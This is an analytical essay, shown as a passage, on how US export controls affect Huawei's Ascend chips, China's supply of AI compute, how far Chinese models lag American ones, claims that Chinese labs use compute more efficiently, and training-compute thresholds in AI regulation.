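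Huawei responded by using more silicon. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, describes how Huawei's flagship Ascend 910 chip, usually called the 910C, joins two identical dies in one package. The dies exchange data over a fast internal link and share eight stacks of memory. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, lists the 910C's speed as 752 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers and its memory bandwidth as 3.2 terabytes a second. Both figures are exactly twice those of the older 910B.

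Huawei improved the package by joining two dies, but the silicon inside stayed much the same. This doubled the performance of each chip, but a factory that is short of wafers gets no more computing from each wafer. It is hard to credit the controls with the idea, since Nvidia's B200 also joins two dies.

The 910C is poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do, because many of its dies came from Taiwan. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. That is enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs.

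### 384 chips as one machine

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 applies the same approach on a larger scale, linking 384 of these chips so closely that software can treat them as one computer. It fills 16 racks, 12 with AI chips and four with only switches. Each of its 48 servers contains eight AI chips and seven switch chips, and another 112 switch chips connect the servers. In total, the machine has 448 switch chips for 384 AI chips. Copper cables cannot carry data this fast for more than a few metres, so Huawei connects the racks with optical fibre.

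In return, a chip can reach any other at nearly full speed. Zuo and colleagues report that communicating between servers reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a millionth of a second of delay. Nvidia's closest equivalent has 72 chips in one rack. The table multiplies Blablová and Rahman's ratings for the 910C and the B200 by the number of chips in each system.

| | One 910C | One B200 | 384 × 910C | 72 × B200 | Huawei's system against Nvidia's |
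|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, trillion 16-bit calculations a second | 752 | 2,250 | 289,000 | 162,000 | 1.8 times |
| Memory | 128 GB | 192 GB | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 times |
| Power rating of the chips | 700 W | 1,000 W | 269 kW | 72 kW | 3.7 times |

Huawei's machine beats Nvidia's on every measure of performance, but it uses more than five times as many chips and about twice as much electricity per calculation. The power figures leave out the switches, optical links and cooling. Huawei's speed advantage is probably smaller in practice. On paper a 910C has 76 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, but researchers at DeepSeek found that it performs only about 60 percent as well. If the whole cluster falls short by the same proportion, and B200s lose no more speed in practice than H100s do, Huawei's lead shrinks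 from 1.8 times Nvidia's speed to about 1.4 times.

China can reasonably accept using extra electricity, since McGuire counts power generation among the areas where the country equals or surpasses the United States. But the tradeoff will worsen as Nvidia's chips become more efficient. Epoch AI notes Nvidia's claim that its new Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the generation that includes the B200.

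The machine suits mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's. With 320 dies working together, Huawei could assign a single expert to each die and use the fast links to carry the traffic between them. Running DeepSeek's R1, each 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second, compared with the 1,850 that DeepSeek reported for each Nvidia H800. The comparison somewhat favors Huawei, because its figure comes from a controlled test and DeepSeek's is an average from a working service.

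Zuo and colleagues write that the design predates the wide use of such models, since a system like this takes several years to build. Planning probably began around 2022 or earlier, so it is unclear whether the October 2022 chip controls prompted the design. Huawei had lost TSMC as a supplier earlier, which is a more direct motive.

### From the 950 to the 960

TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) summarises the schedule Huawei published in September 2025 for its next Ascend chips. The 950PR, for processing prompts and making recommendations, was due in early 2026. The 950DT, for generating text and training models, was due at the end of 2026, followed by the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028.

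The 950 is a step backwards from the 910C in TPP, the American government's measure of chip performance. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives the 950PR's speed as 1,000 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, which makes its TPP 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the 910C. McGuire suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make good dies in quantity, and that most or even all of the dies in earlier Ascend chips may have come from TSMC.

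That is a plausible reading, but TPP leaves out some of what changed. The 910C handles 8-bit integers but not the 8-bit floating-point numbers that DeepSeek used to train V3, so a similar training run would have to use 16-bit numbers, which it processes at 752 trillion calculations a second. The 950 does this work a third faster. It also has about 2.5 times the bandwidth between chips, according to TrendForce. The 910C is still faster at running models in 8-bit integers, at about 1,500 trillion calculations a second.

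*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei split the Ascend 960 into two chips and, in September 2026, brought the training version, the 960DT, forward by three quarters. A Russian article, ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), reports that the 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, against 8 for Nvidia's B300. The chip's planned speed of 2,000 trillion 8-bit calculations a second gives it a TPP of 16,000, almost the same as the H200's.

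McGuire expected no Huawei chip to pass the H200 before the end of 2027, so the 960DT would be well ahead of that forecast if it arrives in early 2027 as planned. But McGuire also projected that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best by the second half of 2027. The 960DT doubles the 950's speed, so it could at most halve that gap.

Huawei's clusters are growing faster than its chips. Converge Digest lists a machine of 8,192 Ascend 950s for late 2026 and one of 15,488 Ascend 960s to follow. In October, ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reported plans to show a 1,024-chip version of the first machine, an eighth of its full size, at a conference in Jinan. Building many full-sized machines would take more chips than Huawei has. McGuire calculates that, even on very generous assumptions about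 production, Huawei could make about 600 full-sized machines by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 of its 72-chip racks.

### Factory output

A system built from weak chips needs many more of them to compensate, and Huawei has two problems getting them.

The first is the factories. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and SMIC cannot buy them. It has to print its finest layers in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. At those rates, an SMIC wafer yields at most slightly more than half as many usable chips as a TSMC wafer with the same design.

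Estimates of the result differ widely, partly because they count different things.

| Period | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000 Ascend 910Bs made | Reports cited by Blablová and Rahman |
| 2025 | 200,000 AI chips made in all of China | US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire |
| 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire |
| 2025 | Up to 1.5 million dies, but 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips | SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire |
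| 2026 | 1 million, or 2 million on aggressive assumptions | McGuire |
| 2026 | About 750,000 of the 950PR alone (target) | Brokers' research |

Shipments suggest that the lowest estimates were too low. *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), from the investment site AdValorem, cites data from the market research firm IDC showing that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up 86 percent on a year earlier. That implies more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025, above the Commerce Department's estimate for all of China for the full year. Some of those chips may have contained stockpiled Taiwanese dies, and IDC may count weaker models that the department left out. At its first-half 2026 pace, Huawei would ship about 1.1 million in 2026, close to McGuire's main assumption.

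The target for the 950PR comes from *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a summary of brokers' research on the Chinese financial portal CFi.CN. If Huawei reaches it, those chips will have the combined rated speed of about 380,000 H200s, roughly what CNAS had expected from all Chinese factories in 2026.

Huawei remains far behind Nvidia by any of these numbers. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia. McGuire reached 4 percent for 2026 only under the aggressive assumptions, so Huawei's production may have exceeded what a sceptic expected a year earlier while still being tiny compared with Nvidia's.

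### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory limited Huawei's chip production in 2025 more than the supply of dies did. The SemiAnalysis estimate in the table includes 1.5 million dies, enough for 750,000 910C chips at two dies each. Those chips would have needed 6 million stacks of memory, at eight per chip, but the estimate implies that Huawei had only 1.6 to 2.4 million. The shortage probably also explains why SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 appears elsewhere as about 800,000 chips, which would have been possible with the available dies if Huawei had had enough memory.

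Chinese firms have not filled the gap in high-bandwidth memory left by the American export limits of 2024. As of November 2026, no Chinese memory maker was producing it in volume, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year*. Huawei ships what it calls its own high-bandwidth memory, but has not named the manufacturer.

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by *The Information* that the 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. American rules bar these South Korean companies from selling that memory to China. *The Information* also reported that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory. A broker in Shenzhen told the publication that one unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the eight stacks a 910C needs would cost about $32,000.

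Scarcity on that scale gives engineers a strong reason to find a substitute, and Huawei has been working on one. According to CFi.CN, its design moves data over 4,096 lines per stack, twice as many as the newest industry standard, so each line can run at half the speed for the same bandwidth. It also bonds whole wafers directly to each other in five layers. A second CFi.CN report, *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026), dated 5 December, relays the brokers' view that this reduces the need for advanced lithography. *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), from the Japanese site すまほん!!, reports that the draft programme of a leading chip conference for February 2027 lists a Huawei paper on the memory.

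This memory is the Huawei hardware that looks most like the gins British inventors built for Indian cotton, because it is a new design aimed at the input that a foreign government cut off. It is unclear whether Huawei can make enough of it. The brokers cover companies that would profit from its success, and they describe the 960 as a showcase for Huawei's own memory, which conflicts with the report that Korean memory will supply most of the 960DT.

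### Controls on chips and controls on tools

American limits on Nvidia's exports guarantee Huawei customers by removing its strongest competitor. But American limits on chipmaking machines and memory also restrict how much Huawei can supply to those customers.

Supply, rather than demand, now limits Huawei's chip sales. Peddie reports that Huawei admitted supply could not keep up, and the brokers in CFi.CN's summary attribute the 950DT's limited supply to capacity rather than a lack of orders. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in September that Huawei had raised the 950DT's price by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent.

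When the factories that make Ascend chips are already full, keeping Nvidia out of China mostly raises Ascend prices and adds little output. Part of the price increase goes to memory suppliers. Huawei can invest its share in new factories and designs, but the factories still need machines that the controls restrict. Letting more Nvidia chips into China now would reduce Huawei's profit before it reduced its output much. Keeping Nvidia out would matter more if the supply limits loosened, because Huawei would then need customers for the extra chips.

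Guaranteed customers do help Huawei by giving it feedback, which doesn't depend on factories. A large community of programmers has used Nvidia's software for many years. Huawei's equivalent dates from 2019, and Blablová and Rahman describe it as prone to bugs and badly documented. Software like this improves when demanding customers use it and complain. In its 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei said that customers had raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek published its models. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reports, citing two unnamed people, that DeepSeek now helps shape the design of Huawei's future chips.

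### What firm-level studies found

Economists have studied how earlier American export controls affected Chinese firms, and their results depend heavily on which controls they looked at.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, examined a 2007 American rule on civilian goods with military uses. The government first proposed to cover 77 categories of goods, then dropped 18 after a review. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported goods covered by the final rule with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after the rule.

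The affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent relative to the comparison group. Their research spending rose by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361 percent more patents in the restricted technologies, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per supplier a year, which implies a starting point of about 0.02, or one application a year for every 50 firms.

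The patent result is more reliable than the research spending result, which lost statistical significance when the study matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one. The sample behind the supplier result may favour suppliers that did well because of the rule, since the tax records that show who supplied whom begin in 2014, seven years after it. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether productivity rose.

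Studies of the Entity List, which targets named organisations instead of goods, find worse results for the sanctioned firms. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched listed firms with unlisted ones that had similar patent histories. After listing, patent applications fell by 9.9 percent, or 14 percent after adjusting for citations from other patents. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors, which suggests that losing collaborators hurt more than losing goods. Firms in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones patented modestly more, in line with the supplier result for 2007.

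*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses the accounts of listed firms to estimate that listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, without a significant effect on solvency. These drops may be overstated, because the data cannot show whether a firm moved business into a new affiliate to escape the list.

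Studies disagree about how listing affects firms' research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (2024) found that research intensity rose by 16.6 percent in the year after listing, partly because of government subsidies, but that innovation output did not improve. If intensity means research spending divided by revenue, as it usually does, a 14 percent fall in revenue would produce that rise with no extra spending. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, compared matched firms from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in either spending or intensity. However, Albertson and colleagues cite four studies in which listing raised innovation, research intensity or patenting.

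Huawei fits both groups of studies, since it is a listed firm and a domestic supplier of a restricted good. The supplier results are more relevant to its AI chips, and they point towards more invention. But patents are a weak measure of progress in chipmaking, where the hard part is making millions of working chips.

### Would China have done it anyway?

China's government had committed to making AI chips before the United States restricted them. Its 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weak point, and large state funds and subsidies for chipmakers followed. The first Ascend 910 came out in 2019, three years before the chip controls. One reading of this history is that the controls changed little, because Beijing would have funded a domestic industry anyway.

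The case that the controls sped up the switch to Chinese chips rests on what Chinese companies bought. They went on choosing Nvidia despite the state's plans. Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, and that more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 used Western chips for training. By the first half of 2026, IDC put Nvidia's share at 34 percent and Huawei's at 28. In September, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, claimed that Huawei's Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but IDC's count for the first half of the year has Nvidia ahead by about 100,000 chips.

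Subsidies alone had not moved customers on that scale, but the American controls and Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese did. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, also credits that pressure for Nvidia's retreat. The effects of the two can't be cleanly separated, because Beijing's push for self-reliance was partly a reaction to the controls.

A larger market share does not mean better hardware, however. Blablová and Rahman conclude that Chinese chips have been catching up, because the speed gap shrank from around tenfold in 2018 to threefold in 2025. But their own specifications show that the gap has widened since the first Ascend 910. Nvidia's best chip was 1.2 times as fast as Huawei's in 2020, 2.6 times as fast in 2022 and 3 times as fast in 2024. McGuire puts the gap at about five times by late 2025.

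Huawei's chips were closest to Nvidia's when TSMC could still make them. They have since improved but fallen further behind, as one would expect if the limits on manufacturing outweighed the boost from protected demand. Unlike Huawei, the French spinners protected by Napoleon's blockade could build the machines they needed. Huawei's engineers have found good ways to compensate for weak chips, but a cluster of 384 chips still needs 768 working dies, and the controls on chipmaking tools and memory determine how many Huawei can get.

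## Whether efficiency closes a gap in computing power

American officials defend chip limits partly as a way to stay ahead of China, however capable both countries become. Huawei makes only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, so Chinese developers who want to keep up have to get more from each chip or borrow from the leaders. They have stayed closer to the leaders than their computing power would suggest, and people disagree about why.

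### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI compares models with an index that combines many tests. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), the index estimates how hard each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the single ability score that best predicts a model's results.

By this measure, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. A newer Epoch AI figure puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, but it compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the Chinese lag has probably shortened too. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released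 eight and a half months apart. When the leading models improve faster, a shorter lag can mean an equally large difference in ability.

How far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails American models depends heavily on the test. On a provisional version of Epoch's index, scaling01 places it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, the lag is only 1.2 to 1.6 months. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. But on a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below an American model seven months older. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of about 3 percent, but this is a difference in test scores and cannot be converted into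 months.

Tests of hacking ability are a useful check because governments run them privately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), finds that the best open models lag the frontier by four to seven months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) finds that K3 performs significantly below the newest American models.

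| Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | CAISI |
| Open-weight models on cyber tests, 2026 | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
| Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |

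Four to eight months is a fair estimate from these figures, but it covers only released models, and American companies sometimes hold back their best ones. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and its staff had access to a version of the model six weeks before the April announcement.

Each of these lags is the time since the leader had the follower's present ability, not the time the follower will need to reach the leader's. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.AI would match Mythos Preview at the end of December 2026, almost nine months after its announcement.

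### How much less computing power China has

Estimates of the gap in computing power run from about fivefold to twelvefold. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of the world's total and China 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. Azhar and Petrovic, in the newsletter Exponential View, put the American advantage at threefold in 2023 and nearly eightfold by early 2026. Phillips-Robins and Tan put it at ninefold to twelvefold. The trend is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses, without much confidence, that the overall gap has not changed much.

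Export controls explain only part of the gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the controls make computing power about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that those companies spent a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Together, those figures imply that American companies bought 6.4 times as much computing power. With the same spending but equal prices, they would still have bought four times as much.

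That split probably understates the effect of the controls, because Chinese firms might spend more if they could buy what they wanted. But money is still a constraint. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

### What the four-to-seven-times estimate measures

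The most cited estimate of a Chinese efficiency advantage comes from *Inside the Chinese AI labs* (Azhar and Petrovic, 2026), written after a visit to 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies. Azhar and Petrovic calculate that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of computing power as scaling laws predict. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's quality to the computation and data its developer used.

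Azhar and Petrovic observe that China had about as much computing power at the end of 2025 as the United States had two years earlier. Chinese companies use roughly half of that computing power to serve customers, so what remains for training matches the American level of mid-2023. That would put Chinese models more than two years behind, but the measured lag is three to eight months. Azhar and Petrovic attribute the difference to efficiency.

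The range can be roughly reconstructed from their figures. If the United States had an eighth of its present computing power two years ago, its stock has doubled every eight months. An eight-month lag then accounts for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of four unexplained in an eightfold gap. Counting only the computing power left for training raises the unexplained factor to nearly seven.

The estimate is therefore a residual, the part of China's performance left after subtracting what its known computing power should have produced. Nobody measured the efficiency directly, and the residual also includes several other factors.

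Ordinary progress is one of them. The calculation assumes that training efficiency stays constant, but it improves everywhere. If costs fall fourfold each year, as Dario Amodei estimates, methods become about 2.5 times as efficient in eight months. A Chinese laboratory that has just matched an eight-month-old American model using current methods would therefore get about 2.5 times as much from each chip as the American laboratory did, even if it were no more efficient than American laboratories are now. Removing that factor lowers the range from 4–7 to 1.6–2.8.

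Unreported chips could shrink the range further. Azhar and Petrovic include data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, but smuggled chips are hard to count. If they missed a third of the computing power inside China, the share that one researcher attributes to evasion, the range would be 1.1 to 1.9.

Distillation could account for the rest. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of training on the outputs of American models since 2024. The agencies said this had let DeepSeek understate V3's cost, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

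These corrections are rough, and a modest Chinese advantage could remain after them. But the case for a large one is weak, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise finds no strong evidence of one in DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2.

The evidence that efficiency closes the gap is better for running models than for training them. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had cut the calculations in attention by an order of magnitude because they had less computing power. A company that tracks AI use in businesses told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about three-quarters of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American models. Running models with less computation lets a country serve more users with the same chips. It doesn't by itself produce a more capable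 model, but it helps with training methods in which a model generates many practice answers.

Azhar and Petrovic compare the Chinese laboratories to Toyota, which learned to make good cars cheaply because steel and capital were scarce in Japan. Toyota's constraint was a shortage of inputs, unlike the 1981 export restraint.

### When the leader uses the same methods

An efficiency gain narrows a gap in computing power only if the leader cannot adopt it too. Suppose a rival has one-eighth of the leader's computing power but uses it five times as efficiently. Its effective compute is five-eighths of the leader's. If the rival publishes its methods and the leader gets the same fivefold gain from them, the ratio returns to one-eighth.

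The next table converts these ratios into time, assuming that the leader's effective compute grows elevenfold a year. That growth is the product of a 2.8-fold gain from more and better chips and a fourfold gain from better algorithms.

| Leader's gain from the rival's methods | Rival's effective compute, as a share of the leader's | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/8 | 2 months |
| Twofold | 5/16 | 6 months |
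| Fivefold | 1/8 | 10 months |

At that speed, even the full eightfold gap amounts to a lag of less than a year, because the leader had one-eighth of its present effective compute ten months earlier. Azhar and Petrovic expected a two-year lag only because they held efficiency constant. The AI Futures Project expects China to be three to six months behind despite a fivefold gap, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses.

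Chinese methods spread quickly. DeepSeek introduced compressed attention memory in May 2024, and Moonshot, Z.AI and Ant Group had all adopted it within about a year. American companies read the same papers but rarely disclose what they use, so outsiders cannot tell how much they gained. Some Chinese work is of little use to them, such as code for managing traffic over slowed links or software for Ascend chips. Chinese companies keep those savings to themselves, but the savings mostly offset limits that American companies never faced.

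*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers the ways a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power might catch up, and whether each would help that laboratory more than the leader. A method that helps both equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

Poorer laboratories probably don't have an advantage in inventing better algorithms. Scarcity may push them toward riskier ideas, since they lose less from a failed experiment than a company training at a much larger scale would lose from a failed run. But richer laboratories can run more tests and pay researchers more. Some inventions also save more computing power at larger scale, as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, did. Epoch AI notes that scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google.

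Leading AI laboratories and their followers can copy each other. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its debut, and several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. But leaders can also copy followers, most easily those who publish their models, and they keep advancing while a follower trains its version.

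Distillation is the exception, because it transfers ability only from the stronger model to the weaker one. Epoch AI estimates that it can cut the computation needed severalfold, though the evidence is patchy. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many tokens, and distillation was part of its method. The gains fade as the copy gets smaller. On a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that the growing use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. The leader can partly control distillation, though, by deciding who may use its best models, and a developer that depends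 on copying has nothing to copy once it catches up.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, separates two effects of better efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of ability. The performance effect lets every developer get better results from the computing power it already has, so the largest investors still reach each new level first.

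Suppose a dangerous ability requires 100 units of effective compute, the leader has 80 and the rival 10, and efficiency doubles every year for both. The leader reaches the ability in four months and the rival in three years and four months. Faster efficiency gains would bring both dates forward and shorten the three-year gap, but the leader would still get the ability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown allow that the leader's advantage can disappear, for example when a task has a ceiling beyond which extra ability adds nothing. On such a task, the rival catches up once it reaches the ceiling, even if it still has less computing power.

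### Experiments need chips too

A chip cap could also slow the search for better algorithms. Epoch AI reports that AI companies, including the Chinese developers Z.AI and MiniMax as well as the American leaders, spend most of their computing power on experiments rather than on final training runs. Every Chinese laboratory that Azhar and Petrovic visited complained that it had too little computing power, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models. Several adopt a change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20 percent, so they would pass up four separate improvements of 10 percent each, which together would raise efficiency by 46 percent.

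However, good ideas don't always need many chips. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and estimates that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. It includes only ideas that succeeded, so it is weaker evidence of how many chips a laboratory needs to find out which ideas work. Among the innovations that used a lot of computation, the amount needed roughly doubled each year.

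Whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), the same quantity that decided where inventors turned in the cotton shortage. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research computing power equally, σ was about 2.6, which means researchers could replace chips fairly easily. But σ was close to zero, meaning researchers could not replace chips, when they counted how many experiments at the scale of the newest models a laboratory could run.

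Suppose a laboratory's chips and researchers contribute equally to its progress, and its chips are cut to an eighth. If σ is 2.6, research output falls to 48 percent, and increasing the number of researchers to 2.4 times the original restores it. If σ is zero, output falls to 12.5 percent and no amount of hiring helps. With four companies and eleven years of data, the study cannot settle which value is right. Zero seems more realistic for methods whose benefits appear only in large models, and 2.6 for ideas like those on Barnett's list that fit on eight chips.

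This complicates the hope, or fear, that scarcity leads to efficiency. When σ is low, a shortage gives researchers the strongest reason to save computation, but it also cuts their research output the most, which makes it hardest for them to find ways to do so.

Automated research would further favor laboratories with more chips. An AI system that does a researcher's work runs on the same hardware as the experiments, so a laboratory short of chips can no longer substitute researchers' work for experiments. Epoch AI expects this effect to become large within a few years, and it could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing power stayed fixed.

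### Spending a lead on safety

Amodei makes the best-known case that a lead makes AI safer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he argues that denying chips to autocracies can slow them by a few years. Democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully and still get there first. Without a lead, any company that stops to test a model risks handing the advantage to a less careful rival. Azhar and Petrovic report Anthropic's view that export controls could keep American AI 12 to 24 months ahead. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in government, gives a broader reason in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He thought the security and economic stakes made it extremely important to be as far ahead as possible.

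How much safety work a leader can do without losing its lead depends on whether the work takes computing power or time. Astral Codex Ten argues that safety measures would not slow the leader enough to make it lose the race. If they took 10 percent of the leader's computing power, an eightfold advantage would become 7.2-fold, and at the growth rate assumed earlier the leader would lose about two weeks. Holding back a finished model for three months would use up far more, between three-eighths and three-quarters of a lead of four to eight months.

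A national lead also does not give any one company the same lead over its domestic competitors. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol 30 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. An American developer that delayed a release by three months would fall behind an American competitor long before a Chinese one, so it has little reason to use the country's lead to slow down on its own. Amodei argues that democracies can restrain competition among their own companies with common rules, but chip controls do nothing to create those rules.

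In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society objects to the assumption that the race to artificial general intelligence will be decisive and give the winner a permanent advantage. That assumption leads to a strategy of maximum acceleration and maximum denial of chips to China. Graylin accepts that the competition is real but warns that acting on an incomplete picture could bring outcomes worse than the threat. The assumption is in tension with Amodei's argument, since a government that believes the winner takes everything will be reluctant to give up any of its lead for testing. The controls could also shorten that lead in the long run if they speed up China's shift to its own chips.

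RAND objects that Washington is focused on the wrong gap, the one between each country's best models. A country with less computing power can still concentrate it on one excellent model, but it can't run as many experiments, support as many leading companies or deploy as many AI systems. The lasting advantage in deployment makes the country with more computing power richer and more powerful, but it doesn't give anyone extra months to test a new model before a rival matches it.

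A lead helps defenders somewhat even if the leader never slows down. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that the largest developers meet dangerous abilities first, so they can warn others and help build defences before those abilities spread. For hacking, UK AISI has measured how much time passes before anyone can download a comparable model. It was six to ten months through most of 2025 and fell to four to seven months in 2026.

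## Rules and treaties that count computation

Governments also count computation to identify AI models that might be dangerous, whoever builds them. They usually set a training threshold, a number of calculations above which a developer has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious accidents. Lawmakers use computation as a proxy for what a model can do because they can write a number into law and developers can estimate their total before training starts. The proxy becomes less accurate as developers learn to do more with each calculation.

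### Thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The duties may apply even if the developer keeps the model in-house (Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

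California and New York set the threshold higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets it at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same threshold and also covered some models distilled from a model above it.

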